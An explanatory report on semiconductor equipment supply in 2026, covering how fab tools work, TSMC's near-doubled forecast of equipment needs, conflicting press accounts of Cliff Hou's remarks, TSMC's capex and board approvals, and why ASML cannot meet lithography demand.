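# Chipmaking equipment shortages in 2026 and TSMC's near-doubled demand for tools

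## What machines fill a chip factory, and how does an order become chips?

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, into computer chips. The industry calls each machine a tool and the factory a fab. Five companies make most of the tools in an advanced fab: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI processors, buys from all five. In 2026, tool deliveries seem to limit the supply of advanced chips more than fab construction does, as TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) describes.

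### One layer of a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned films, with transistors (tiny electronic switches) at the bottom and wiring above them. A fab builds the stack from the bottom up on a wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, and makes all the chips on that wafer together. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen large chips to thousands of small ones, according to ASML's online explainer *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023).

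The tools stand in a cleanroom, a dust-controlled space inside the fab. Nikon's *Fabricating high-precision, multifunctional semiconductors* explains that even a tiny bit of dust on a lens or wafer can spoil a circuit at this scale, which is why the people inside wear full-body suits. A company has to finish the cleanroom before installing the tools.

Each layer starts with deposition, in which a tool lays a thin film over the whole wafer. The film may be a conductor, an insulator or a semiconductor, depending on the layer's purpose. Applied Materials and Lam Research are the main makers of deposition tools.

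Then the fab prints a pattern on the film. A coating machine, most often from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist across the wafer. A lithography machine, or scanner, then uses ultraviolet light to project this layer's pattern onto the wafer. The pattern comes from a plate called a reticle, and the scanner's optics shrink it. In the more common kind of resist, the areas that the light hits become soluble, and a developing step washes them off, leaving a stencil on the wafer.

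The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine the stencil can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners focus their light with lenses. The more capable ones, called immersion DUV scanners, also pass the light through a film of water just above the wafer, and fabs use them for many layers of even the most advanced chips. For the finest patterns, fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Glass absorbs EUV light, so EUV scanners use mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and it sells a standard version, low-NA, and a newer one, High-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and a wider cone prints finer detail. According to Guru3D, a High-NA machine resolves 8 nanometres in a single exposure, compared with 13 for a low-NA machine.

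An etcher then cuts away the film wherever the resist stencil leaves it bare. Dry etchers use gases, and wet etchers use chemical baths. Cutting too deep damages the layers underneath. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials compete in the etcher market. On some layers, the fab also fires ions into the exposed silicon to change how well it conducts, and it may heat the wafer in a furnace to repair the crystal. It then strips off the leftover resist.

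Other tools prepare and check the wafer before the next layer is added. Cleaning tools, which Tokyo Electron also sells, rinse away residue. Polishing tools, for which Applied Materials is the leading supplier, flatten the surface because a scanner cannot keep a bumpy wafer in focus. Inspection and measurement tools, a market KLA dominates, detect defects and measure whether the new pattern lines up with the one below.

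Then the fab starts again on the next layer. The steps do not always come in the same order, and some layers skip a few, according to an article on the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. Advanced chips take a lot of work because they need many rounds. In 2017 estimates reproduced in that article, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, put the number of patterned layers at 40 to 50 for a chip of the 28-nanometre generation, about 60 for 14 or 10 nanometres and 80 to 85 for 7 nanometres. The 7-nanometre generation takes more than 1,000 processing steps, according to MKS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The number of rounds grew partly because some patterns are too fine for one DUV exposure, so a fab has to split them across two or more rounds of printing and etching. EUV lithography removes some of those extra rounds.

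A wafer therefore passes through the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and a fab needs each kind in the right proportion, because extra etchers cannot make up for a shortage of scanners.

### Nodes, and what TSMC does

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, meaning the set of recipes, materials and design rules used to make chips with features of a certain size. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, also called 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre. The numbers once corresponded to a length on the chip, but now they are only names.

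Chips made on a newer node are faster or use less power, and fit more transistors into the same area. N2 offers 10 to 15 percent more speed than TSMC's 3-nanometre process at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent lower power use at the same speed, with over 15 percent more density, as LaPedus reports in *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Ecosystem Conference*. The next full node, A14, should bring a similar gain over N2 when volume production starts in 2028.

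Old nodes stay in production long after new ones arrive. In the second quarter of 2026, N5 accounted for 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, N3 for 30 percent and the newly launched N2 for only 3 percent, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A tool can also serve more than one node over its life, and TSMC has been converting some of its N5 tools to make N3 wafers.

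TSMC is a foundry, or contract manufacturer, that makes chips other companies design. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in that quarter. Dependence on TSMC is unusually concentrated at N3. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), Nvidia's Rubin processors, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3, Meta's MTIA and a good part of AMD's range all use some version of N3. The paper lists only two competitors, Samsung and Intel, and ranks TSMC clearly ahead of both.

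A chip designer cannot switch foundries quickly. It has to learn the new foundry's technology, run test chips and wait while the foundry prepares capacity. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July that this takes about five years.

Chipmakers usually measure a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it can process in a month. TSMC sorts its sites into three sizes: about 10,000 wafers a month, about 25,000, and more than 100,000. It has six of the largest sites and puts their combined capacity in 2025 at more than 13 million wafers, or roughly 1.1 million a month. That capacity covers processes ranging from 2-nanometre to ones more than twenty years old, so only a fraction of it can make AI processors.

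Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends in a year on buildings and equipment. In July TSMC set its 2026 capex at 60 to 64 billion dollars. About 70 to 80 percent of that goes to advanced processes, about 10 percent to specialty ones, and the rest to packaging, testing and mask making. Much of this spending adds no output in the year it is recorded, because tools take time to become productive.

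### From order to finished chip

Lead time is the time between ordering a tool or part and receiving it, whereas cycle time runs only from the start of production to the end. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, has confused the two in print, according to EmbeddedRelated. An EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive after it is ordered, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, but building and testing it takes less than half that time. This work took about 22 weeks until recently, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, wants to cut it to 15 or 16. The order presumably spends the rest of the lead time waiting for a place on the assembly floor or for parts.

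ASML then takes the machine apart, packs it and ships it. The journey probably adds a few weeks at most, but reassembly takes far longer. Intel counted 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and 40,000 bolts in the EUV scanner it installed in Ireland, and it had already spent 18 months designing and building the space for it. A buyer with a finished cleanroom has done that work but still has to assemble the machine. Braun's *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* reports that Intel took just under five months to install its first High-NA scanner, which weighs about 165 tons, at its site in Oregon. That is probably near the upper end of installation times, because the machine was new to everyone involved and an etcher or a deposition tool is much smaller.

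The chipmaker then qualifies the tool by checking that it works as it should. For Intel's scanner, this began with calibration, which Guru3D expected to take several weeks to months. The buyer also runs acceptance tests against the contract. According to Bits&Chips, the targets for ASML's newer High-NA model include a speed of 175 wafers an hour and an overlay accuracy of 0.7 nanometres, which means each layer must land within that distance of its proper place over the one below. The fab then runs trial wafers and tunes its recipe until enough of the chips work. This is fairly quick for a tool joining a running production line but takes much longer for a new process, around 24 weeks by the trade association's estimate.

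Production wafers go in only after that, and they take months to come out. In 2021, the association put the time at about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. This fits an industry rule of thumb of one to two days per patterned layer. At a day and a half each, 80 layers take 120 days, or about 17 weeks. TSMC may well be faster. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, TSMC was aiming for one day per layer about a decade ago and beating that on its established nodes.

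The wafers spend most of those weeks waiting for tools. Tools are so expensive that chipmakers try to keep each one busy all the time, so they always keep wafers waiting in front of it. Starting fewer wafers would shorten the queues, but the fab would then make fewer chips.

The last stage, packaging and testing, can take up to six more weeks, according to the association. A diamond saw cuts the wafer into chips, and each good chip goes onto a substrate, a small baseboard that connects it to the rest of the computer. AI processors need a more complex process called advanced packaging. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. Both the packaging and the memory can run short even when there are enough wafers.

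The timeline below shows the stages, one after another, for an EUV scanner going into a finished cleanroom. It includes no time for shipping and counts "several weeks to months" of calibration as one to three months.

| Stage | Short case (weeks) | Long case (weeks) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly and testing at ASML | 15 | 22 | TNW |
| Installation | 21 | 21 | Braun |
| Calibration and acceptance | 4 | 13 | Guru3D |
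| Wafer processing | 14 | 20 | EmbeddedRelated |
| Packaging and testing | 6 | 6 | EmbeddedRelated |
| Total | 60 | 82 | |

That is 14 to 19 months, assuming ASML starts building on the day of the order. Replacing the first row with the real lead time of more than a year brings even the short case to at least 97 weeks, or about 22 months. The installation figure is the least certain number here, but halving it would still leave more than a year and a half between the order and the first packaged chips. The wait is shorter for simpler tools with shorter queues, but the wafers still need three to six months in the fab and in packaging.

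The schedule for TSMC's second Arizona fab is a check on the installation and calibration times in the table. Construction was complete by January 2026, when TSMC told investors that it would install tools during the year and start high-volume production in the second half of 2027, according to a transcript on SemiWiki. By July, TSMC planned to start moving tools in during the fourth quarter, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the production target had not changed as of 5 December. TSMC is therefore allowing between 7 and 14 months from the first tools to volume production. Installation and calibration take 6 to 8 months for one scanner, and it makes sense that a whole fab would need longer, because TSMC also has to bring up a new production line.

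The wait is even longer if the cleanroom isn't finished. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.

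## What did TSMC say had nearly doubled?

TSMC said its forecast of how much equipment it would need to buy in 2026 had nearly doubled. By July 2026, the estimate had grown to 1.9 times what it was at the end of 2025. Cliff Hou, a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer, gave the number on 2 September at Semicon Taiwan, the chip industry's trade show in Taipei. Some outlets instead reported it as a rise in equipment demand, in the number of machines or in spending. By the evening of 3 September, one website was claiming that TSMC had blamed a worldwide tool shortage.

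### Hou's statement

Hou was speaking in an informal panel discussion at the end of a forum for executives. Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), lists the other speakers. Tien Wu of the chip packager ASE moderated, and the other guests were the heads of MediaTek, which designs chips, Foxconn, which assembles electronics, and Unimicron, which makes substrates. Hou also chairs the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, and the organiser's page, SEMICON Taiwan's *Dr. Cliff Hou*, puts that title at the top. He was speaking for the industry as well as for TSMC, and much less formally than the company does when it gives investors a budget.

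Lin (2026) gives the fullest account of Hou's words in *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*, a report for the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times. Hou said he had not seen demand grow this fast, or change this often, in 30 years, about as long as he has worked at TSMC. He said that if the need for equipment was 1 at the end of 2025, it was 1.5 a quarter later and 1.9 in July. He called coping with that much growth in six months a major challenge for Taiwan's whole chip industry.

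He said that in response TSMC was building 13 fabs in Taiwan at once and another five or six abroad, whereas in the past it could manage only four or five at a time. It still could not meet demand. He also worried about losing performance between stages of production. AI systems depend on packaging and on how well the parts work together, so suppliers have to make sure that performance gained at one stage is not lost at the next.

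The tool forecast rose by 50 percent in the first quarter and then by about 27 percent between the end of March and July.

### What the figure measures

Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026), CNA's English report, gives the clearest definition of the baseline, which is TSMC's forecast at the end of 2025 of how much equipment it would need to buy in 2026. The Chinese version in Newtalk adds that TSMC needs the equipment to satisfy its customers. Eastmoney's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, likewise says that TSMC assessed what customers would want in 2026 and planned its equipment purchases accordingly.

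The tool forecast starts from the chips customers want and works back to the machines needed to make them. TSMC may order fewer machines than forecast, because suppliers cannot deliver them or because it doubts all the demand will last. Customers who fear a shortage also have a reason to request more chips than they will use, which would raise the forecast.

Deliveries lag behind orders, and the tools add capacity only once they are installed. TSMC could not get an extra EUV scanner in 2026 by ordering it in July, because the lead time is too long. Part of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore probably reflects tools that TSMC needs but cannot get this year, however much it spends.

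Hou gave only ratios, with no unit. The forecast could refer to the number of machines or their total cost, which can grow at very different rates. Suppose a chipmaker plans to buy 10 scanners and 90 cheaper tools, then finds it needs 10 scanners and 180 cheaper tools. Its tool count has grown to 1.9 times the plan, but the cost has grown by much less, because it needs no more of the expensive scanners. The Chinese reports don't make clear which measure he meant. Eastmoney uses a word that means "quantity needed", which slightly suggests the number of machines, but Newtalk uses an expression that can mean either "how much" or "how many".

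The forecast may include tools for packaging and testing, since neither Lin nor CNA limits it to wafer fab equipment, the machines that process wafers.

The forecast has probably not fallen since July. On 23 November Hou told reporters that no customers had changed their orders or shipments and that long-term demand remained strong, according to Newtalk's *台積電侯永清：AI成長趨勢不變 未見客戶調整訂單或出貨* (2026).

### Where the reports disagree

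Park (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, a report for the Korean site iNews24, gives the same end point but puts the middle number, for the first quarter, at 1.25 instead of 1.5. That would mean the revisions sped up, from 25 percent in the first quarter to 52 percent in the months after it, whereas 1.5 would mean they slowed down.

The evidence for 1.5 is better. Lin was at the event and reported it the same day, and so did CNA, in both languages. Park credits Bloomberg and Taiwanese media, and the 1.25 may well come from Bloomberg, since Lin and CNA both give 1.5. Only a recording of the panel would settle the figure for certain.

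CNA explicitly reports that the forecast covers the year, but Park also describes it as a forecast of quarterly purchases, and Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026) refers to "quarterly equipment procurement estimates". "Quarterly" more likely describes how often TSMC updates the estimate, and Caixin's phrase can be read that way too. If it instead meant that the amount TSMC needs to buy in a single quarter had nearly doubled, the need for the whole year would have grown by less than 90 percent, because the early quarters were already over.

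The Taipei Times differs most, reporting that TSMC raised its capital expenditure budget twice within six months, expanding "overall outlays" by about 90 percent from the estimate at the end of last year. This cannot be right. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the budget rose in July from 52–56 billion dollars to 60–64 billion. A 90 percent increase on the middle of the old range would have been about 103 billion. The two increases the newspaper reports match the two revisions of the tool forecast, so it seems to have applied Hou's numbers for tools to the capital budget.

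Translation may explain some of these differences. The Taipei Times quotes Hou as saying "we have never seen the demand increase that much, that frequency of changes", which sounds like a transcript of spoken English. If the panel was in English, the Chinese reports are translations, and their exact wording is weak evidence of what Hou said.

Other reports are correct but shorten the claim in a way that could mislead. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) summarises Lin's article but omits the word "estimate", describing "equipment demand" itself as rising from 1 to 1.9. Lin's own headline does the same. A reader could easily think TSMC was buying 1.9 times as much equipment as before.

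According to CNA, whose reading is the best supported, a forecast of TSMC's equipment needs for all of 2026 nearly doubled, rising from 1.0 to 1.5 and then to 1.9. The unit is unknown.

### How many plants TSMC is building

The reports also differ on the number of plants. Lin, CNA and Park all report 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, for a total of 18 or 19, which Caixin rounds to about 20. The Taipei Times reports 25, including advanced packaging plants, and gives a past figure of five or six a year.

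Packaging plants could explain the gap, but the locations make this unlikely. The Taipei Times also puts 13 of the plants in Taiwan, so all the extra ones would have to be abroad, bringing the total there to 12, yet TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. The gap might instead come from a remark, reported by Newtalk, that TSMC is now building at almost four to five times its old pace. The Taipei Times has "fivefold", and five times five plants is 25. This is a guess, but 18 or 19 plants is roughly four times as many as four or five.

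"Nearly 20" is the safer count. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) repeats the higher number but credits the Taipei Times, so it adds no independent support. It also gives 7 September as the trade show's opening date, although Hou spoke there five days earlier.

| Report | What rose to 1.9 | First quarter | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Estimated need for equipment | 1.5 | 13 in Taiwan, 5–6 abroad |
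| Focus Taiwan | Equipment to buy this year | 1.5 | 13 in Taiwan, 5–6 abroad |
| Eastmoney | Equipment for this year's customer demand | 1.5 | Nearly 20 |
| Park | Quarterly purchase needs | 1.25 | 13 in Taiwan, 5–6 abroad |
| Caixin Global | Quarterly procurement estimates | Not given | About 20 |
| Taipei Times | Overall outlays | Not given | 25, with packaging plants |

Even the right count is a poor measure of how much capacity is coming, because TSMC's sites vary widely in size and Hou did not give the capacity of the new ones. Park writes that the 13 projects in Taiwan include expansions as well as new construction.

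The new plants also do not fully explain the tool forecast, because a fab that TSMC started building in 2026 will not need most of its tools until 2028 or so. The extra equipment for 2026 must be mainly for fabs that were already close to completion or already in production.

### What Tom's Hardware added

The American technology site Tom's Hardware covered the statement on 3 September in *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. It took the tool forecast from Focus Taiwan and cited Bloomberg for TSMC's admission that it could not meet all its customers' demand. It gives the correct series of figures, 1.5 and then 1.9.

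The article also contains some interpretation. It treats the forecast as a number of tools, although Focus Taiwan refers only to an "amount of equipment". It argues that TSMC's size makes it very hard to find enough machines when its needs jump. The headline also says TSMC's budget is rising "amid tool shortages".

Hou said that TSMC could not meet demand even with nearly 20 fabs under way, which refers to chipmaking capacity in general. He does not mention a tool shortage in Lin's account or in CNA's. The only shortage that Park and Caixin connect with TSMC's building programme is a shortage of experienced construction workers.

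Another panelist, Unimicron chairman Shan-Chieh Chien, did talk about tool suppliers. According to Focus Taiwan, he said the industry depends on small and medium-sized Japanese companies for critical tools and materials, and that those companies are short of capacity themselves. But TrendForce makes clear that he was talking about substrates, which are made with different machines from the ones that process wafers in TSMC's fabs.

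Hou had said only that demand exceeded capacity. On the evening of 3 September, Hardware Compass' *Drasztikusan növeli gépigényét a TSMC* (2026), a Hungarian article that closely follows the one in Tom's Hardware, went further. It reported that TSMC could not serve all its customers because of a global tool shortage, and attributed that explanation to TSMC.

The Tom's Hardware headline may still be right. TSMC's estimated needs nearly doubled in about half a year, and some tools take more than a year to arrive, so TSMC will probably have to wait for some of them. But Hou's figure measures only how much equipment TSMC wants, so evidence of a shortage has to come from what the toolmakers can deliver.

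## Why did TSMC's budget rise by only about 15 percent?

The most likely reason is that much of the extra equipment will arrive after 2026, and TSMC will pay for it then. The tool forecast covers what TSMC needs, while the capital budget covers what it expects to pay in the calendar year. Between the start of 2026 and July, the forecast rose by 90 percent and the budget by 14.8 percent. Tom's Hardware noticed the mismatch in September and suggested another reason, that the number of tools does not rise in proportion to their cost. That may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

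### The budget and its revisions

In January, TSMC expected to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, according to Capital Brief's *TSMC to spend up to USD56b in 2026 as AI demand booms*. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that in April TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, pointed investors to the high end of that range. He raised the range to $60–64 billion in July. In October, TSMC raised its sales growth forecast but left the spending range unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

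| 2026 | Capex guidance (billion dollars) | Change from January's midpoint | Tool forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52–56 | | 1.0 (end of 2025) |
| April | High end of 52–56 | Up to 3.7% | 1.5 (end of March) |
| July | 60–64 | 14.8% | 1.9 |
| October | 60–64 | 14.8% | Not given |

TSMC raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget forecast from 54 billion dollars in January to 62 billion in July. That 14.8 percent increase is a revision to the plan for a single year, as is Hou's 1.9-fold increase for tools. Growth over the previous year is much larger. TSMC spent 40.9 billion dollars in 2025, so January's midpoint was already 32 percent higher and July's is 52 percent higher. The tool forecast therefore nearly doubled from a plan that was already ambitious.

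The budget also rose later than the forecast of tool demand. By the end of March, TSMC's estimated need for tools had grown by half, yet in April Huang raised the midpoint of the budget by at most 2 billion dollars.

TSMC has not given a budget figure for 2027. In October it said it was too early to do so, but that it expected to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that includes a transcript of the call. Zhang also lists analysts' forecasts for 2027, which are 85 billion dollars from Goldman Sachs, 90 billion from UBS and an average of 75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

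### What a 90 percent larger tool bill would cost

TSMC does not publish how it splits its budget between tools and buildings. The 70 to 80 percent that goes to advanced processes presumably pays for both.

If we assume tools made up 70 percent of January's midpoint, the tool bill would have been 37.8 billion dollars and everything else 16.2 billion. If the tool bill rose by 90 percent, to 71.8 billion, and TSMC paid all of it in 2026, the budget would be 88 billion dollars, which is 26 billion more than the July midpoint.

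The spending packages that TSMC's board approves each quarter offer a rough check on the 70 percent figure. Equipment of all kinds made up about 74 percent of the November 2026 package, based on the categories in EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026), which gives no source for its breakdown. The share was about 67 percent in May and at most 52 percent in February, based on figures in *TSMC's Record Tool Orders Hint at Another CapEx Shockwave* (Nenni, 2026), an analysis on the industry site SemiWiki. The same calculation gives a budget of 79 billion dollars with a 52 percent share and 90 billion dollars with a 74 percent share.

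A 90 percent larger tool bill would fit into the actual budget only if tools made up no more than about 16 percent of the January plan. That share is far too low for a chipmaker, so either the tool bill did not grow by 90 percent or TSMC will not pay all of it this year.

### Could the extra tools be cheaper?

If Hou was counting machines, TSMC's spending on them could have grown much more slowly than their number. Under the 70 percent assumption, though, TSMC would have to get 90 percent more tools while spending only 21 percent, or 8 billion dollars, more. The extra tools would cost, on average, less than a quarter as much as those in the original plan.

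Some of TSMC's expansion tends to involve cheaper purchases. When it converts N5 tools to make N3 wafers, it needs new machines only for the steps the old ones cannot handle. Tom's Hardware also points out that upgrades to existing fabs add to the demand for machinery.

The board's approvals suggest that TSMC did not shift heavily toward cheaper tools. In May the board approved about 21 billion dollars of equipment for advanced nodes, the most in any quarter in the records Nenni uses, which begin in late 2019. He found no new money for packaging or specialty processes in the May approvals, and TSMC's own announcement lists only advanced capacity and fab construction as main purposes. Advanced fabs need every kind of tool, including the most expensive scanners, so it is hard to see how the average price could have fallen so far. A cheaper mix might explain a few billion dollars of the gap.

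### Could the forecast cover a longer period?

Tom's Hardware describes the forecast as the number of tools TSMC needs to buy "over the following year". If TSMC always looked twelve months ahead, the July estimate would run to the middle of 2027, and Hou would have been comparing a later, busier period with calendar 2026. The analysts' forecasts for 2027 are 39 to 67 percent above January's midpoint, so the difference in periods could explain much of the 90 percent increase.

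Little evidence supports this, however. CNA reports that the forecast is for equipment purchases this year, and none of the reports on Hou's talk mention a moving window.

The meaning of "buy" may matter more. If TSMC orders a scanner in December 2026, it has arguably bought the machine that year, but the scanner will arrive in 2027 or 2028. A forecast of one year's orders can therefore include tools that belong in the budgets of several later years.

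### Could TSMC be choosing to buy less than it needs?

TSMC does adjust its customers' requests downward. In July Wei told analysts that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", according to TSMC's transcript. If Hou's forecast used the customers' own numbers, TSMC might have budgeted for only part of it.

By October there was less sign of such caution. TSMC had sent its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres. Wei described the feedback as good and said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC still judged that demand exceeded supply (Park, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It was not short of money either, as it held 126 billion dollars in cash and securities at the end of September, about twice its capital budget for the year.

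### What the board has approved

TSMC's board approves capital appropriations at its quarterly meetings. An appropriation allows the company to commit money to certain purposes, such as installing advanced capacity or building fabs. TSMC can then place orders, but it spends the money over time as construction progresses and suppliers deliver. Only the spending counts as capex, so a surge in orders should appear in the appropriations well before it appears in the capex budget.

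TSMC's *Board of Directors Meeting Resolutions* (2026) and its equivalents for other quarters give the totals for four of the last six meetings. The August 2025 figure comes from Investing.com's *TSMC approves dividend, major capital spending and bond issuance following board meeting* (2025). EconoTimes and 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, give the same total for November 2026.

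| Board meeting | Approved (billion dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 20.7 | Investing.com |
| November 2025 | 15.0 | TSMC |
| February 2026 | 45.0 | TSMC |
| May 2026 | 31.3 | TSMC |
| August 2026 | 29.4 | TSMC |
| November 2026 | 40.9 | EconoTimes |

The four approvals of 2026 add up to 146.6 billion dollars, more than twice the year's budget. Even if TSMC spends its full budget of 64 billion this year and takes all of it from these packages, it will have more than 82 billion left for later years. The worked example requires only 26 billion of tool payments to come after December.

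Approvals have also grown about as fast as the tool forecast, which rose by a factor of 1.9. At its August and November meetings, TSMC approved a total of 35.6 billion dollars in 2025 and 70.4 billion in 2026, nearly twice as much. The close match is probably luck, because the approved packages include buildings and vary a lot from one meeting to the next. Still, TSMC's commitments have grown far more than its budget for the year, as one would expect if it is ordering tools now and paying for them later.

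### Nenni's comparison

In May, Nenni calculated that TSMC's board had approved about 55 billion dollars for advanced-node equipment alone over the previous twelve months. The company's guidance at the time was roughly 56 billion for everything, including buildings, packaging and specialty processes. He assumed that TSMC spends an appropriation within about a year, and concluded that it would have to either slow down or raise its budget. He thought a rise in July was increasingly likely, and TSMC did raise its guidance that month.

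TSMC's announcements confirm his totals for February and May, but they list purposes without an amount for each, so they cannot confirm the 55 billion dollars for advanced-node equipment. That figure is plausible, because it would be 49 percent of the 111.9 billion dollars the board approved over those twelve months, and EconoTimes puts the equipment's share of the November package at 48 percent.

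Nenni's assumption about timing does not fit TSMC's later spending. If TSMC spent every appropriation within a year, it would spend about 112 billion dollars in the year after the May meeting. It spent 15.7 billion in the second quarter and 13.8 billion in the third, an annual rate of 59 billion. TSMC must therefore take well over a year, and perhaps close to two, to spend what it appropriates. This makes the conflict Nenni saw in the 2026 budget much milder, because a good part of the 55 billion would not have been spent in 2026 anyway.

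The investment research firm Morningstar also seems to expect the larger increases later. After the July call, it raised its forecasts of TSMC's capex for 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22 percent, more than the 15 percent TSMC added to its 2026 budget.

### Are suppliers holding the budget down?

Normal lead times would push some payments into 2027 even if every supplier delivered on schedule. TSMC's statements suggest that suppliers are also struggling to deliver enough. In July Huang said that TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance and did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion. In October he mentioned the early planning again but acknowledged that tool supply was tight, and the prepared remarks in Zhang's transcript do not repeat the assurance about bottlenecks. Park also reports that TSMC expects chip supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and its capital spending to become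 much larger.

The spending figures are consistent with a limit on deliveries. Capex fell by 12 percent between the second quarter and the third, just after TSMC had raised its budget. But quarterly capex is uneven, and construction schedules could also explain the drop.

The budget cannot show how much of the delay is the suppliers' fault. If a scanner arrives after 2026, most of the payment falls in a later year, whether TSMC ordered it too late or the supplier delivered it late.

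## Why can ASML not meet the demand for lithography machines?

Chipmakers have raised their forecasts faster than ASML and its suppliers can raise output. In July 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that the company had the capacity to meet demand. On 14 October he said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML had not cut its plans in the meantime; it still expected to ship more EUV scanners in 2026 than it had promised in the spring, and still planned 30 percent more for 2027.

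ASML's output grows slowly because a single company supplies some of the most difficult parts of a scanner, and because ASML has a limited number of places to assemble the machines.

### How an EUV scanner works

An EUV scanner has to make its own light, because no ordinary lamp or laser produces enough at such a short wavelength. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. Each droplet is roughly a third as wide as a human hair. A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it into a disc, and the second turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. Trumpf, a German machine builder, is ASML's only supplier of the laser.

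A curved mirror next to the plasma collects the light and sends it into the scanner, where more mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the reticle. In an EUV machine, the reticle is also a mirror, with the chip pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs the light. Another set of mirrors, the projection optics, shrinks the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. This all happens in a vacuum because air, like glass, absorbs EUV light.

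Even the best mirrors lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection, so after ten reflections less than 3 percent is left. The resist on the wafer needs a certain dose of light, and a weak beam takes longer to deliver it. A stronger source therefore lets the same machine print more wafers an hour.

The wafer lies on a stage, a platform that magnets hold up and move without contact. The scanner prints by sweeping a narrow strip of light over the pattern, so the reticle and the wafer must move in opposite directions and stay aligned to within nanometres, with the reticle moving four times as fast. Meanwhile, the scanner measures the next wafer on a second stage.

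### Which parts are slow to make

The mirrors are probably the slowest part of an EUV machine to make. Zeiss, a German company, is ASML's only supplier of EUV optics. It polishes each mirror until the surface is accurate to a small fraction of a nanometre, then coats it with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, measuring the mirror repeatedly throughout. The work takes months, and extra staff alone would not speed it up much, because Zeiss also needs more of the specialised machines that do the polishing and measuring.

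In July, ASML's managers gave an example of how optics limit what the company can build (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The NXE:3600D, an older low-NA model, needs its own version of the projection optics. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, expected ASML to use up its remaining supply in 2026. After that, ASML cannot build the model even if a customer wants one.

In the second and more damaging example, ASML expected demand for its immersion DUV scanners to fall, so in 2025 it had Zeiss, which also makes the lenses for these machines, prepare for far fewer of them. Demand rose instead, and in April ASML (2026) said that this had given the year's immersion output "a bit of a slow start". ASML and its suppliers have since caught up, but only to about 130 machines for the year, roughly the number for 2025, so ASML lost about a year of growth in immersion scanners.

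Suppliers were better prepared for low-NA EUV. Dassen said they had already invested heavily in the parts with the longest lead times, and that the task now was to get the most out of that capacity. This helps explain how ASML could raise output so quickly in 2026. Once the suppliers reach full capacity, a further increase will need new investment and more time.

### Can ASML assemble machines faster?

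ASML builds each scanner in a cabin, an enclosed bay inside its cleanroom. Dassen aims to cut assembly and testing from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16.

Faster assembly raises output without new buildings. A cabin that finishes a machine every 22 weeks makes 2.4 a year. Cutting that to ASML's target of 15.5 weeks would raise output to 3.4 a year, or 42 percent more. If every cabin reached the target, the gain would exceed the 30 percent increase ASML plans for 2027.

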